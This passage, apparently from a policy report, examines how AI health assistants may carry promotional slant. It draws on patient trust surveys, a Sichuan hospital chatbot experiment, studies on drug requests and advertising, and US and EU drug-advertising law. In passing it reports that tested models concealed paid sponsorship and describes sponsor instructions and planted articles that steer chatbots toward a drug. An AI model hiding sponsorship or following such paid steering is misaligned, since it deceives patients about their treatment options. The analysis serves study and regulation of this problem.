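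Of people who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. People who distrust AI are less likely to try it, so this difference doesn't mean that using it builds trust.

Some evidence also suggests that people act on what a chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Among those who had discussed health, 73% said so. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

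These are self-reports, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so the question must have been easy to say yes to. Most of the advice was sensible, and the researchers' software blocked anything that looked harmful. When the model had personal information about the participant, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. This result is relevant to the health assistants that now connect to medical records.

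*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. This offers patients limited protection against promotional answers, which often come with a good justification, such as a 25% reduction in a five-year trial. Patients also seem to struggle with answers of mixed quality. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised study of nearly 1,300 people in which chatbot users had trouble separating good recommendations from bad ones. They made no better decisions about medical scenarios than people who used ordinary searches or their own judgement.

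Many patients see a clinician after asking an AI assistant, and the clinician may correct a slanted answer. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Many of the others presumably had minor questions, but any who decided on a treatment did so without that follow-up.

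### A chatbot before the appointment

The best evidence that a chatbot's slant can affect medical care comes from a study in Sichuan, China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered some patients at a large public hospital a chatbot to consult before seeing a specialist.

The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 and randomised both physicians and patients. The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of 179 physicians to see some patients with chatbot access and the other 62 to see none. When a patient booked online with one of the 117, the researchers randomised whether that patient received a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits to these physicians, 5,828 with access and 5,838 without. The researchers used another 6,010 visits to the other 62 physicians to check whether doctors changed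 how they treated all their patients.

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Most described their symptoms and asked what was wrong. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o classify what the chatbot wrote about tests and medicines:

| Topic | Replies that mention it | Of these, recommend it without caution | Of these, include a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
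| Medicines in general | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |

Patients themselves mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages and medicines in 11.4%, so the chatbot usually raised the subject.

Care then moved in both directions, in line with the advice:

| Outcome of the visit | Average across all visits | Change with access, in percentage points (standard error) | Estimated change among those who used the chatbot |
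|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (0.6) | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 (0.7) | −13 |
| Antibiotic | 13% | −1.5 (0.6) | −9 |
| Diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (0.8) | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (0.7) | −7 |

The standard error indicates how much an estimate could vary by chance. An effect more than about twice its standard error is hard to explain by chance, so the results for prescriptions and tests are fairly reliable, but the result for return visits is not. Spending on medicines fell slightly, and total spending showed no clear change.

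The last column divides each effect by the share of patients who used the chatbot. For prescriptions, that is 4.6 ÷ 0.171, or about 27 points. Unlike the 4.6, this figure depends on the assumption that the link made no difference to patients who ignored it. It also applies only to the kind of people who chose to use the chatbot, who were more often young, male and employed. A fall of 27 points is surprisingly large, given that the conversations averaged little more than one exchange each. It would be good for another hospital to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that number.

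Both effects occurred mainly with doctors who said they valued what patients learn elsewhere, and were much weaker with those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. Doctors didn't change how they treated patients without access. When the same patients came back three to six months later, the effect on prescriptions had disappeared. Their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this result is only marginally significant.

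Patients with access also seemed less willing to follow their doctors' advice. In a survey, 84.5% of them intended to follow it fully, compared with about 90% of the others. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records showed no clear difference in whether patients bought their prescribed medicines or completed their tests.

### Why the direction matters

Tests and prescriptions changed in opposite directions, which fits the content of the chatbot's advice much better than a general change in patients' attitudes. Both should have risen if the chatbot had simply made patients more demanding, and fallen if it had made them suspicious of doctors in general.

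However, Chen and colleagues didn't randomise the direction of the advice, because every patient with access got the same chatbot. When a patient describes symptoms more clearly, a doctor might order a test and wait for the result before prescribing. Doctors might also order tests defensively when a patient seems well informed. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that testing rose most among doctors who welcomed patients' input, which looks more like doctors agreeing to requests. An experiment that gave two groups of patients chatbots with opposite slants would resolve most of this uncertainty.

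Chen and colleagues attribute the slant here, which wasn't promotional, to developers' fear of liability. A developer could face a lawsuit if its model recommends a drug that injures someone, but it risks very little by recommending a blood test, which the patient or the health system pays for. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of the aims for its models' behaviour.

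Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the same tendency in all of them. The models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, so the tendency may not come from the hospital's financial interest in the services it provides. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%, which suggests that caution depends partly on developers' choices and not just on medical evidence.

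The experiment therefore makes it much more plausible that a promotional slant would also affect care, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. A promotional assistant would usually encourage patients to take a medicine rather than avoid one. Patients can refuse a prescription on their own, but they need a doctor's agreement to get one.

### Asking a doctor for the drug

To measure how readily doctors agree to patients' requests for medication, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors posing as patients to 152 primary care physicians in three American cities. The actors made 298 unannounced visits in 2003 and 2004. They portrayed either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event, for which the case for an antidepressant is much weaker. At each visit,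 the actor was randomly assigned to ask for a particular brand, ask about medication in general, or make no request.

| What the actor asked for | Major depression: prescribed an antidepressant | Adjustment disorder: prescribed an antidepressant |
|---|---|---|
| A particular brand | 53% | 55% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |

Asking for a drug by brand name raised the prescribing rate for patients with adjustment disorder from 10% to 55%, about the same as the rate for patients with major depression who made the same request.

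But requests also helped patients who were seriously ill. Kravitz and colleagues counted an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional or a follow-up visit within two weeks as minimally acceptable care for major depression. Only 56% of the actors who asked for nothing received it, compared with 90% of those who named a brand and 98% of those who asked about medication in general. Doctors were also more likely to record a diagnosis of depression when the actor asked for medication (88% compared with 65%), according to the US National Institute of Mental Health notice *Actor patients requests for medications boost prescribing for depression*.

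The general request worked best for patients with depression, and it led to less prescribing than the brand request for patients with adjustment disorder. The second difference could be due to chance, because each figure in the table is based on only about 50 visits. Still, the results suggest that an assistant could provide much of the benefit by telling a depressed patient to ask about treatment, without naming a brand.

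Doctors may respond differently now, and antidepressants are unusual in being both heavily advertised and underused. Recent evidence on requests is limited. In *Medical Students and Clinicians' Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*, Willis, Tham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 98 people about requests for drugs advertised on social media. Those who worked both online and in person reported more requests than those who worked only in person, averaging 3.15 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. The most frequent requests were for weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. But 85 of the 98 were medical students and only six were physicians, and the researchers recruited participants through personal networks. The survey also didn't measure how often anyone prescribed the requested drugs.

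### What television advertising did to prescribing

Actors' requests show what happens once a patient asks, but most people who see an advertisement never ask. Shapiro (2022), in *Promoting Wellness or Waste?*, estimated the overall effect of American television advertising for antidepressants by comparing people who live near each other but on opposite sides of the border between two television markets. These neighbors see different amounts of advertising but have similar weather and job prospects, so differences in their prescriptions are more likely to come from the advertising.

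A 10% increase in advertising led to 0.3% more new prescriptions, which cost about $32 million. Absence from work then fell, saving about $770 million, or 24 times as much. Shapiro found no effect on drug prices, the share of generics, switching between drugs or adverse effects. If these results are right, the average extra prescription did more good than harm, which is the strongest evidence yet for defending advertising on the grounds that it brings undertreated people to a doctor.

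The estimate of the benefit is less certain than the estimate of the extra prescriptions. Shapiro (2018), in a brief on an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that the effect on missed work was hard to measure precisely because many things affect how often people miss work. The calculation also leaves out benefits and harms that don't appear in work or medical records, such as how patients felt on the drug.

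Studies of other drugs have also found that advertising brings people into treatment. Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood (2023) studied the surge in advertising that followed Medicare's new drug coverage for older Americans. Younger people in areas with many older residents also saw more advertising, and they started treatment more often and took their medicines more reliably. The advertising also increased the use of unadvertised generics.

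The evidence of competition between similar brands is clearer for cholesterol drugs. *Ask Your Doctor?* (Sinkinson and Starc, 2015), a working paper on statins, found that a 10% increase in a company's television advertising raised its revenue by 0.76%, while the same increase by its rivals lowered it by 0.55%. The study estimated these effects using election campaigns, which disrupt other advertising more in some places than in others. The 2019 version attributes the effect mainly to new customers. That may explain why Shapiro found no increase in switching, since brands can compete for patients starting treatment without anyone changing drugs.

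The benefits of television drug commercials may not carry over fully to assistants. A commercial reaches people who had no plans to seek treatment, whereas someone asking an assistant about Tavorel is already considering it. The benefit could be similar for someone who asks why they are always tired and learns that they might be depressed, but someone choosing between two heart drugs gains little from a promotional answer except a preference for one of them.

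### When the seller supplies the doctor

A doctor is a weaker safeguard when the patient reaches the doctor through the drug's maker. In *Big Pharma's New Sales Scheme* (2025), Durbin, Sanders and two other US senators investigated websites where Eli Lilly and Pfizer advertise their drugs and link to telehealth companies. Of the 4,394 people who had a consultation through Lilly's site in the second half of 2024, 74% received a prescription, as did 85% of the 325 people who had one through Pfizer's site.

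These percentages alone can't show overprescribing. In the Sichuan hospital, 87% of visits ended in a prescription, and people who click through from a drug maker's website have often already decided they want a drug. The senators had no comparison group, and not every prescription was for the sponsor's product.

According to their report, at 9amHealth, a company that treats obesity and diabetes, 83% of the patients who came from Lilly's site received a prescription, compared with 39% of all the company's patients. The two groups probably wanted different things, so the difference doesn't prove that the link with Lilly changed doctors' decisions. But some of the arrangements gave clinicians little opportunity to make an independent judgment. Cove, a migraine service, let patients select a drug before the consultation, and one of Pfizer's partners told clinicians in a job advertisement to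 expect six to ten visits an hour.

An assistant on such a site could, within minutes, answer the patient's questions, recommend the drug and pass the patient to someone who can prescribe it. Patients can get supplements and many private tests without a prescription.

### Comparing the harms

The possible harms differ greatly in how serious they are and how much evidence supports them. This table runs roughly from the least to the most serious for one patient:

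| Possible harm | Likely cost to the patient | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A switch between equivalent drugs | Usually little | Advertisements change models' choices, and statin advertising moves sales between brands |
| A costlier drug | Money, for little or no gain in health | Models' brand preferences raised spending in a simulation, but antidepressant advertising had no detectable effect on prices or generic use |
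| An unnecessary test | Money, worry and sometimes overdiagnosis | Chatbot access increased testing, though nobody assessed which tests were unnecessary |
| An unneeded prescription | Money and side effects | Requests greatly increased prescribing for adjustment disorder |
| An unproven treatment from a clinic | Possibly a great deal of money, injury or delay to effective care | Chatbots link to the sellers, but their effect on purchases is unknown |

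A switch between equivalent drugs is probably the most common of these. In the drug advertisement experiment, models mostly switched between acceptable treatments, and a doctor has little reason to refuse such a switch.

Whether patients pay more is less certain. An assistant that repeatedly uses a brand name could lead people to ask for the brand, but doctors, pharmacists and insurers often prefer the generic. That preference may partly explain why Shapiro found no effect on prices. It can't help when a drug is too new to have a generic version, which is also when its maker tends to advertise most.

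The evidence is most direct for tests, because the Sichuan experiment involved a real chatbot and real patients. An extra 2.7 tests per 100 visits would add up to a large number across a national health system. But those patients had symptoms, and their doctors had agreed to the tests, some of which may have found something important. A healthy person who orders a full-body scan after reading an assistant's answer has more to lose from overdiagnosis, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

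Kravitz and colleagues tested real doctors and found strong evidence that a patient's request can lead to an unneeded prescription. It is still unknown whether an assistant's answer would lead a patient with adjustment disorder to make that request.

Unproven treatments are the most worrying case because the clinic that sells the treatment also employs the doctor who approves it. They are also the case with the least evidence about what patients do after reading a slanted answer. The stem cell audit counted links to sellers but did not measure how many families followed a link and paid for treatment.

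## What advertising rules require and whether they reach an assistant

In the United States, a company that advertises a prescription drug's benefits to patients must also tell them about its risks. Whether an assistant has to do the same depends mainly on who runs it and who paid for the answer. A one-sided paragraph about Tavorel could be illegal on the drug maker's website but legal when a general chatbot repeats it to the same patient.

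### What a drug advertisement must contain

The central provision is section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Public Citizen quotes in its petition. Under it, a drug is "misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell, unless its advertisements truthfully give its generic name, its ingredients and a summary of its side effects, contraindications (reasons not to take it) and effectiveness. The FDA's detailed rules on prescription drug advertising are in *21 CFR Part 202*.

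| Requirement | What the advertiser must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fair balance | Present risks in depth and detail comparable with the claims about benefit | Any advertisement that makes claims about a drug |
| Brief summary | Give each side effect, warning and contraindication in the approved labelling that is relevant to the advertised use | Print, and broadcast unless the advertiser makes adequate provision |
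| Major statement | Give the most important risks within the advertisement itself | Television, radio and telephone |
| Adequate provision | Give the audience a way to get the full labelling, such as a website or toll-free number | Television, radio and telephone, in place of the brief summary |

The brief summary is often several pages long, so television advertisers prefer to mention a website. The statute also requires advertisers to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". Congress told the FDA in 2007 to set standards for this, and the agency did so in a rule, *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023). The rule requires the risks to appear on screen as text while a narrator reads them in plain language, without sounds or images likely to interfere with understanding.

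Advertisements that name a drug without mentioning its use do not need a brief summary, unless the drug carries a boxed warning about a serious hazard. A drug maker's assistant could rarely rely on this exemption because patients usually mention the use in their questions. If someone asks about migraine and the assistant replies with only the name of a drug, it has in effect recommended that drug for migraine.

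Advertisers must also give the generic name alongside the brand name. An advertisement that used only "Vyvanse", as some chatbots' answers do, would break this rule.

### Tavorel's advertisement, corrected

The copywriter's passage about Tavorel would probably fail the fair balance test. It gives a 25% reduction in heart attacks but mentions bleeding only to say that 98% of people taking the drug had no serious bleeding. The FDA's regulation prohibits selecting information in a way that makes a drug appear safer than the evidence shows. A company lawyer might change the passage to this:

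> Tavorel lowers the risk of heart attack by 25%. Tavorel can cause serious bleeding. In a five-year trial, 2% of people taking Tavorel had serious bleeding, compared with 1% of untreated people. Ask your doctor about Tavorel.

With a brief summary attached, this version would be much more likely to comply. It is an improvement because a patient can now see that the drug doubles the risk of serious bleeding, but it still gives the benefit only as a relative figure. Public Citizen points out that the regulations don't require advertisers to give an absolute risk reduction or any other figure for benefit. A company that describes a benefit without numbers can presumably describe the harms without numbers too and still claim that the two descriptions are comparable.

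The corrected version also leaves out the older, cheaper drug. Fair balance is between the benefits and risks of a single product, so an advertiser can satisfy it without mentioning any other treatment.

Under another clause, an advertisement fails if it leaves out facts that are material in light of its claims, or material to what may happen to someone who uses the drug as suggested. This doesn't generally oblige Tavorel's maker to name other drugs, because an advertisement that only describes Tavorel makes no claim about them. A lawyer could argue that a cheap, equally good alternative is a material fact, and the argument would be fairly strong if the advertisement called Tavorel the best option for preventing a heart attack.

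The rules on comparisons give companies another reason to avoid the subject. An advertiser can't suggest that its drug is safer or more effective than another without substantial evidence, or misuse a finding of "no significant difference" to claim that two drugs are equivalent. These rules are sensible, but a company takes a legal risk when it makes a comparison and usually takes none when it leaves one out. If a patient asked Tavorel's assistant about the older drug, a cautious company would have it reply, "Your doctor can tell you about other treatments."

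### Enforcement since September 2025

The FDA had largely stopped enforcing these rules by 2023. It sent over 130 enforcement letters a year in the late 1990s and three in 2023, according to a fact sheet from its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On 9 September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum directing HHS to ensure that advertisements give more information about risks. The FDA promised to write to every company with an approved drug and to send dozens of letters about particular advertisements.

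The FDA sent more than 40 "untitled letters" in 2025 and 2026, compared with five in 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026). An untitled letter alleges a violation but is less serious than a warning letter. If a company doesn't cooperate, the FDA can ask a court to stop the advertisement, and criminal charges are possible.

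*Beyond The Fine Print*, a June column in Life Science Leader, reports that some of the 2026 letters concern an advertisement's overall impression on consumers. Judging the overall impression suits assistants better than checking sentences one at a time. But it probably wouldn't make companies mention alternatives, because the FDA would still be judging the impression of one drug's benefits and risks.

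HHS also promised to extend oversight to "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions", as well as to influencers and targeted advertising. This is the clearest official statement so far that American regulators consider chatbots part of drug promotion. But a fact sheet can't give the FDA power over a company that the law doesn't cover, and Public Citizen wrote in a 2026 petition that the agency had not yet expanded its oversight to AI-generated health content. It also reported that only seven of the 40 warning letters the FDA's advertising office sent between 2017 and 2023 concerned sponsored posts on social media, so the office was doing little about online promotion even before companies began adding assistants.

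In its April 2026 budget request, the FDA asked Congress for a law under which a drug would be misbranded if an advertisement lacked fair balance or gave a misleading impression of the drug's approved uses or effectiveness (Beier and Osborn, *Trump’s New Drug Advertising Proposals Fall Short on Public Health*). It is unclear how much this would add, since the existing regulation already makes a drug misbranded if its maker's advertisements lack fair balance. Putting the standard in the statute might make it easier to defend in court.

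### The plan to end adequate provision

The largest proposed change concerns television. According to Latham & Watkins, adequate provision has been in the regulations since 1969, although HHS calls it a loophole that the FDA created in 1997. Advertisers made little use of it on television until 1997, when the FDA explained in draft guidance that they could satisfy it by directing viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a print advertisement and a healthcare provider.

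The government's regulatory agenda for 2026 includes a proposed rule, "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", that would remove the provision and require broadcast advertisements to contain the full brief summary. The agenda sets publication for December 2026, followed by a public comment period that usually lasts 60 to 90 days. No news of its publication had appeared by early December, and the current rules apply until the FDA issues a final version.

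Lawyers for the industry expect the change to end most television drug advertising, because nobody would pay to have several pages of side effects read aloud. Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts*, reports that specialists in drug regulation agree. The FDA seems to agree too, forecasting "a decrease or cessation of product advertising" (quoted in Zywicki, 2026, *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*).

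What would happen online is less clear. EMARKETER's *Trump agenda pushes for full safety disclosures in drug ads* notes that the published abstract refers to radio and television but doesn't specify whether the rule would cover digital advertising. *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025), from the law firm Covington, takes a broader view and includes social media among the places where a brief summary would become necessary.

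A rule about broadcasting doesn't easily cover an assistant that answers in writing, but it might cover one that patients speak to by telephone, since the existing regulation lists telephone systems alongside radio and television. The rule could also affect assistants indirectly. Latham & Watkins expect companies to consider moving money from television to print and digital channels, and some of that money could pay for brand websites and the assistants on them. The rule could therefore increase the promotional text that general chatbots find, even though it is meant to reduce one-sided advertising.

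### A drug maker's own assistant

A drug maker has the weakest argument of any operator that the rules don't apply to its assistant. The FDA's regulation covers advertisements that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone else to issue, so Tavorel's maker couldn't escape responsibility by hiring a software company to run the assistant.

The assistant's answers might legally be "labelling" rather than advertising. Labelling includes not only the label on the package but also brochures, recordings and similar material describing a drug. According to the agency's training slides, *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024), promotional labelling must come with the full prescribing information, whereas advertising needs the brief summary. But both must be truthful, reveal material facts and balance benefits with risks.

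On 20 October 2026, the FDA (2026) announced final guidance on apps that companies distribute for use with their prescription drugs, such as symptom trackers, dose reminders and health coaching tools. In most cases, the FDA will treat what these apps show users as promotional material.

The earlier draft (FDA, 2023) covered software distributed by or for a drug company if the output explains or supplements information about the company's drugs. The output counts as labelling "whether static or dynamic", which seems to include an answer that a model has just written. If the final guidance kept this definition, a brand website's assistant would probably fall within it, although most of the draft's examples concern people who already take the drug. Guidance isn't legally binding, but the requirement for balance comes from the law itself, so it would be strange if a company could avoid it by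 delivering the content of a brochure through an assistant.

Pfizer's Health Answers is a harder case because it covers health in general and summarises other publishers. An answer about sleep that names no Pfizer product is unlikely to count as drug promotion. But if a patient asks about a Pfizer drug and the assistant summarises a favourable Healthline article, Pfizer is distributing a description of its own product, even though someone else wrote it. The regulation specifically covers claims a company makes through published literature or quotations, so citing Healthline probably wouldn't protect Pfizer.

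### A general chatbot that quotes the maker

Suppose a patient asks a general chatbot about Tavorel. The chatbot searches the web, finds the drug maker's page and repeats the sentence about 25% fewer heart attacks without the warning about bleeding. The page complies with the rules because it includes the warning at the bottom. The chatbot's developer didn't make, pack or distribute Tavorel and received no money from anyone who did. The patient has read an unbalanced description, but neither company appears to have broken the drug advertising rules.

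The FDA's 2023 draft on software is consistent with this. It excluded developers with no connection to the drug company, even if they intended people to use their software with a particular drug.

The analysis changes when a drug's maker has paid for promotion. If Tavorel's maker buys a labelled box beside the answer, the text in the box is an ordinary drug advertisement and has to meet the usual requirements. If the maker pays for a sponsor instruction that leads the assistant to recommend Tavorel, there is a good argument that the maker caused someone to issue the recommendation. The case is less certain for planted articles. A company that pays for a favourable article is responsible for the article, but a chatbot that later uses it has itself selected it from many pages, so the FDA would have to show that the company caused the answer as well as the article.

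The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has broader but less specific powers. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. The agency considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. By long-standing agreement, the FDA takes the lead on prescription drug advertising and the FTC on advertising for most other health products.

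Secret sponsorship would be a fairly easy case for the FTC. Most people would want to know that a company had paid for a recommendation, and many of the models that Wu and colleagues tested concealed the sponsorship. A chatbot that repeats a slanted page without being paid would be a much harder case. The FTC would have to show that the answer was misleading as a whole, and the law it enforces doesn't require risks to get as much attention as benefits. The developer could also reply that it warns users to check medical answers, though a general warning wouldn't necessarily excuse a misleading answer.

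### Telehealth companies and clinics

A telehealth company may advertise, prescribe and arrange delivery of a drug that another company makes. Whether the FDA's advertising regulation covers the telehealth company's assistant depends on whether the company counts as a distributor or is promoting the drug on the maker's behalf. The regulation is more likely to apply to the telehealth services that the senators investigated, which patients reached through Lilly's or Pfizer's website, than to an independent service that offers several companies' drugs.

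The FDA clearly believes it can act against some of these sellers. In March 2026, it sent letters to 30 telehealth companies about "false or misleading" marketing of compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026). GLP-1 drugs include the active ingredients of Ozempic and Wegovy. Pharmacies prepare the compounded versions themselves, and the FDA doesn't check these for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale. The agency sent the letters under its existing powers, so a seller whose assistant made the same claims would presumably be at risk too.

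Beier and Osborn note that sellers of compounded drugs still don't have to state prominently by law that the FDA has never evaluated the product. The April budget request would require this disclosure and would prohibit sellers from presenting trial results for an approved drug as though they applied to a compounded one. An assistant could easily present results this way without anyone intending it when a patient asks how well compounded semaglutide works, because a search will mostly find trials of the approved versions.

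Clinics mainly sell examinations, procedures and advice, and section 502(n) covers none of these. A clinic's assistant can therefore describe a full-body scan without mentioning overdiagnosis, and this doesn't violate the fair balance rule. The section also doesn't cover supplements or most of the private tests that influencers promote. A clinic that recommends Tavorel while treating patients isn't normally the drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, so the section normally doesn't apply to that recommendation either.

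The FTC can act against a commercial clinic that makes deceptive claims, but it has no general authority over genuine non-profit organisations, which include many American hospitals. State consumer protection law, medical boards and malpractice suits may fill part of this gap, but usually only after a complaint or an injury. A patient who had an unnecessary scan may never realise they have cause to complain.

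Stem cell clinics are a partial exception, because a clinic that processes cells into a product the law treats as a drug could count as a manufacturer. Selling an unapproved drug would then be a much more serious problem than a lack of fair balance in its assistant's answers.

The fair balance rule is therefore strictest for the big drug makers, which already employ many people to review their advertising. It mostly doesn't cover the supplements, tests and clinics that assistants find the least independent information about.

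### Fixed copy and generated answers

The rules are written for an advertisement that is a finished piece of text or film. A company's reviewers approve it, the company sends it to the FDA when it first appears, and every patient sees the same thing. Companies can ask the FDA for comments earlier, but it doesn't normally approve advertisements in advance.

An assistant produces new text for every question. Suppose Tavorel's assistant has 10,000 conversations a month and gives three answers in each. If a reviewer needed five minutes per answer, checking all 30,000 would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time employees, and patients would have to wait for their answers.

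In its 2023 draft, the FDA required companies to submit promotional output, and any updates to it, when they first distributed it. Software updates that left the output unchanged, such as security patches, didn't need a submission. This works well for an app with 50 screens. For generated answers, a company could perhaps submit the passages it had approved, its instructions to the model and a sample of test conversations. That would show the FDA what the assistant usually writes, but not what a particular patient received. Updating the model could also change thousands of answers even if the approved material stayed the same.

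It is also unclear what counts as the whole advertisement. The FDA's regulation applies the requirement for a true statement to the entire advertisement, and correct information in one part doesn't correct a misleading claim in another. If an assistant describes Tavorel's benefits in its first answer and the risk of bleeding in its fourth, the complete transcript might look balanced, but a patient who stopped reading after the first answer wouldn't learn about the bleeding. Judging each answer separately would protect that patient better, but it would also require adding risk information to a reply about how to store the tablets.

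Patients can also ask about topics that a copywriter would avoid. An advertisement can't recommend a drug for a use that isn't in its approved labelling, so television commercials don't mention such uses. But a patient might ask Tavorel's assistant whether the drug would help with migraine, and a general model might mention a small trial from its training data, which could put the company in violation. Limiting the assistant to approved material reduces this risk, which is one of the better reasons for drug makers to do it.

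Enforcement depends on someone noticing the problem. Anyone can record a television commercial and complain about it, but usually only the patient and the operator see a conversation with an assistant. Public Citizen doubts that the FDA could keep up with personalised marketing even if it tried. Even a regulator with every transcript would be unable to detect some slants. If an advertisement only led a model to recommend one acceptable drug instead of another, as in the experiment by Omar and colleagues, the FDA would have no violation to cite in a letter.

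In one respect, an assistant could serve the purpose of the rules better than fixed copy. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) notes that the FDA once advised companies against giving consumers exhaustive lists of risks. The agency wanted the brief summary to focus on "the most important risk information" in language consumers would understand. An assistant could begin with serious bleeding, ask whether the patient has ever had a bleeding ulcer, and explain the less common risks on request. A rule requiring several pages of side effects in every reply would make such a conversation nearly impossible.

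### Where advertising to patients is illegal

The European Union and the United Kingdom ban companies from advertising prescription drugs to the public. Canada allows advertisements that name a drug without saying what it is for, according to Public Citizen. In these places, whether a drug maker's assistant complies with the law depends on whether it is advertising, and balancing its claims is not enough.

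Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, defines advertising by its purpose, as any information or inducement designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of a medicine. Its advertising rules exclude correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a particular medicine, and general information about health that doesn't refer to any medicine, even indirectly.

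A company could argue that its assistant only answers patients' specific questions, such as how to store Tavorel or whether it is safe with ibuprofen. That argument is reasonable for a narrow service that responds only when asked. It is much weaker if the assistant suggests the next question, compares Tavorel favourably with other drugs or offers to find a doctor who prescribes it.

The EU's highest court considered a similar problem in 2011, in a case between the drug companies MSD and Merckle. It held that a manufacturer may publish a prescription drug's package leaflet on a website where only people looking for the information will find it, as long as the text is complete and unaltered. But the manufacturer may not select or rewrite the information in a way that only an advertising purpose can explain.

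This standard is difficult for a language model to meet because the model selects and rewrites text. An assistant that displayed the relevant section of the leaflet word for word would be fairly safe legally, but less useful to a patient who found the leaflet confusing. One that put the leaflet into plain language might still be legal if its purpose was clearly to explain, because under the court's ruling an alteration counts as advertising only if nothing else can explain it. A company would be in a stronger position if its assistant simplified the harms as carefully as the benefits.

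These bans restrict what companies do, but they don't keep promotional text out of the answers patients read. Someone in Manchester or Munich can ask a general chatbot about Tavorel in English, and the chatbot may retrieve the American brand website. Drug advertising already crossed borders long before chatbots. Public Citizen cites a 2008 study of three drugs in Canada, which found that American television advertising was associated with increased use of one of them, the bowel drug tegaserod. Manufacturers later withdrew tegaserod in both countries over heart safety concerns. A chatbot could pass on the same kind of promotion with fewer signs that it came from abroad.

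### The dispute over a ban

Public Citizen wants the FDA to ban prescription drug advertising to the public in the United States as well. It mainly argues that better enforcement can't solve the problem, because companies design advertisements to persuade. A misleading advertisement can run for months before the FDA sends a letter, and even a compliant one can lead a doctor to prescribe something the patient doesn't need. The group adds that there is no evidence of worse health in countries with a ban.

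That last point is weaker than it sounds, because those countries differ from the United States in many other ways, and the lack of evidence could mean that few people have looked for it. Shapiro's work on antidepressants suggests that a ban could harm people with untreated depression.

The petition also has a legal weakness. It asks the FDA to ban advertising under section 502(n), but that section sets out what advertisements must contain, including the wording of a notice in published advertisements aimed at consumers, so Congress evidently expected such advertisements to exist. A ban passed by Congress would avoid this objection, and Zywicki notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ilhan Omar have introduced legislation to impose one.

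Any ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. In a 1976 case about advertising drug prices, the Supreme Court recognised that the Constitution protects commercial speech. In 2002, it struck down a ban on advertising compounded drugs. Beier and Osborn, who both spent much of their careers at drug companies, conclude from the 2002 ruling that the government may require advertisers to be truthful but must restrict truthful speech as little as possible.

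The plan to end adequate provision tests this principle because it would be a disclosure requirement. HHS argues that the rule would only require companies to state "factual and uncontroversial" information, and that they could advertise as they did before 1997. Opponents reply that requiring a disclosure too long to broadcast amounts to a ban. The FDA's own forecast that advertising might cease supports the opponents' view of the practical effect. A court would still have to decide whether this effect makes the rule unconstitutional, and whether a shorter list of risks would protect patients just as well.

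Another objection, separate from the constitutional one, is that the rule is paternalistic. Zywicki argues that patients should get information and make choices with their doctors, and that the rule contradicts the administration's own promise to let them do so. Beier and Osborn add that people without a regular doctor would lose the most, since they may learn from an advertisement that their condition is treatable.

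The objection to paternalism can also support stricter rules for drug makers' assistants. Someone who trusts patients to make their own choices should want them to know their options. A rule could require a company's assistant to disclose that other treatments exist when a patient asks about them, and to link to an independent comparison. This would give patients more information while still letting the company promote its drug.

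The company might still object that the government was forcing it to advertise its competitors. Side effects in approved labelling are fairly easy to defend as factual and uncontroversial, but deciding which drugs are reasonable alternatives is partly a medical judgement. A rule that required only a link to an official guideline would probably be easier to defend, because neither the company nor the model would have to make that judgement.

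Regulating independent chatbots would be harder still. The Supreme Court gives commercial speech less protection than other speech, and an unpaid answer about Tavorel isn't an offer to sell it. A law governing how such a chatbot describes a drug could therefore face a tougher constitutional test than the rules for the drug's manufacturer.

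## How to measure promotional slant and reduce it

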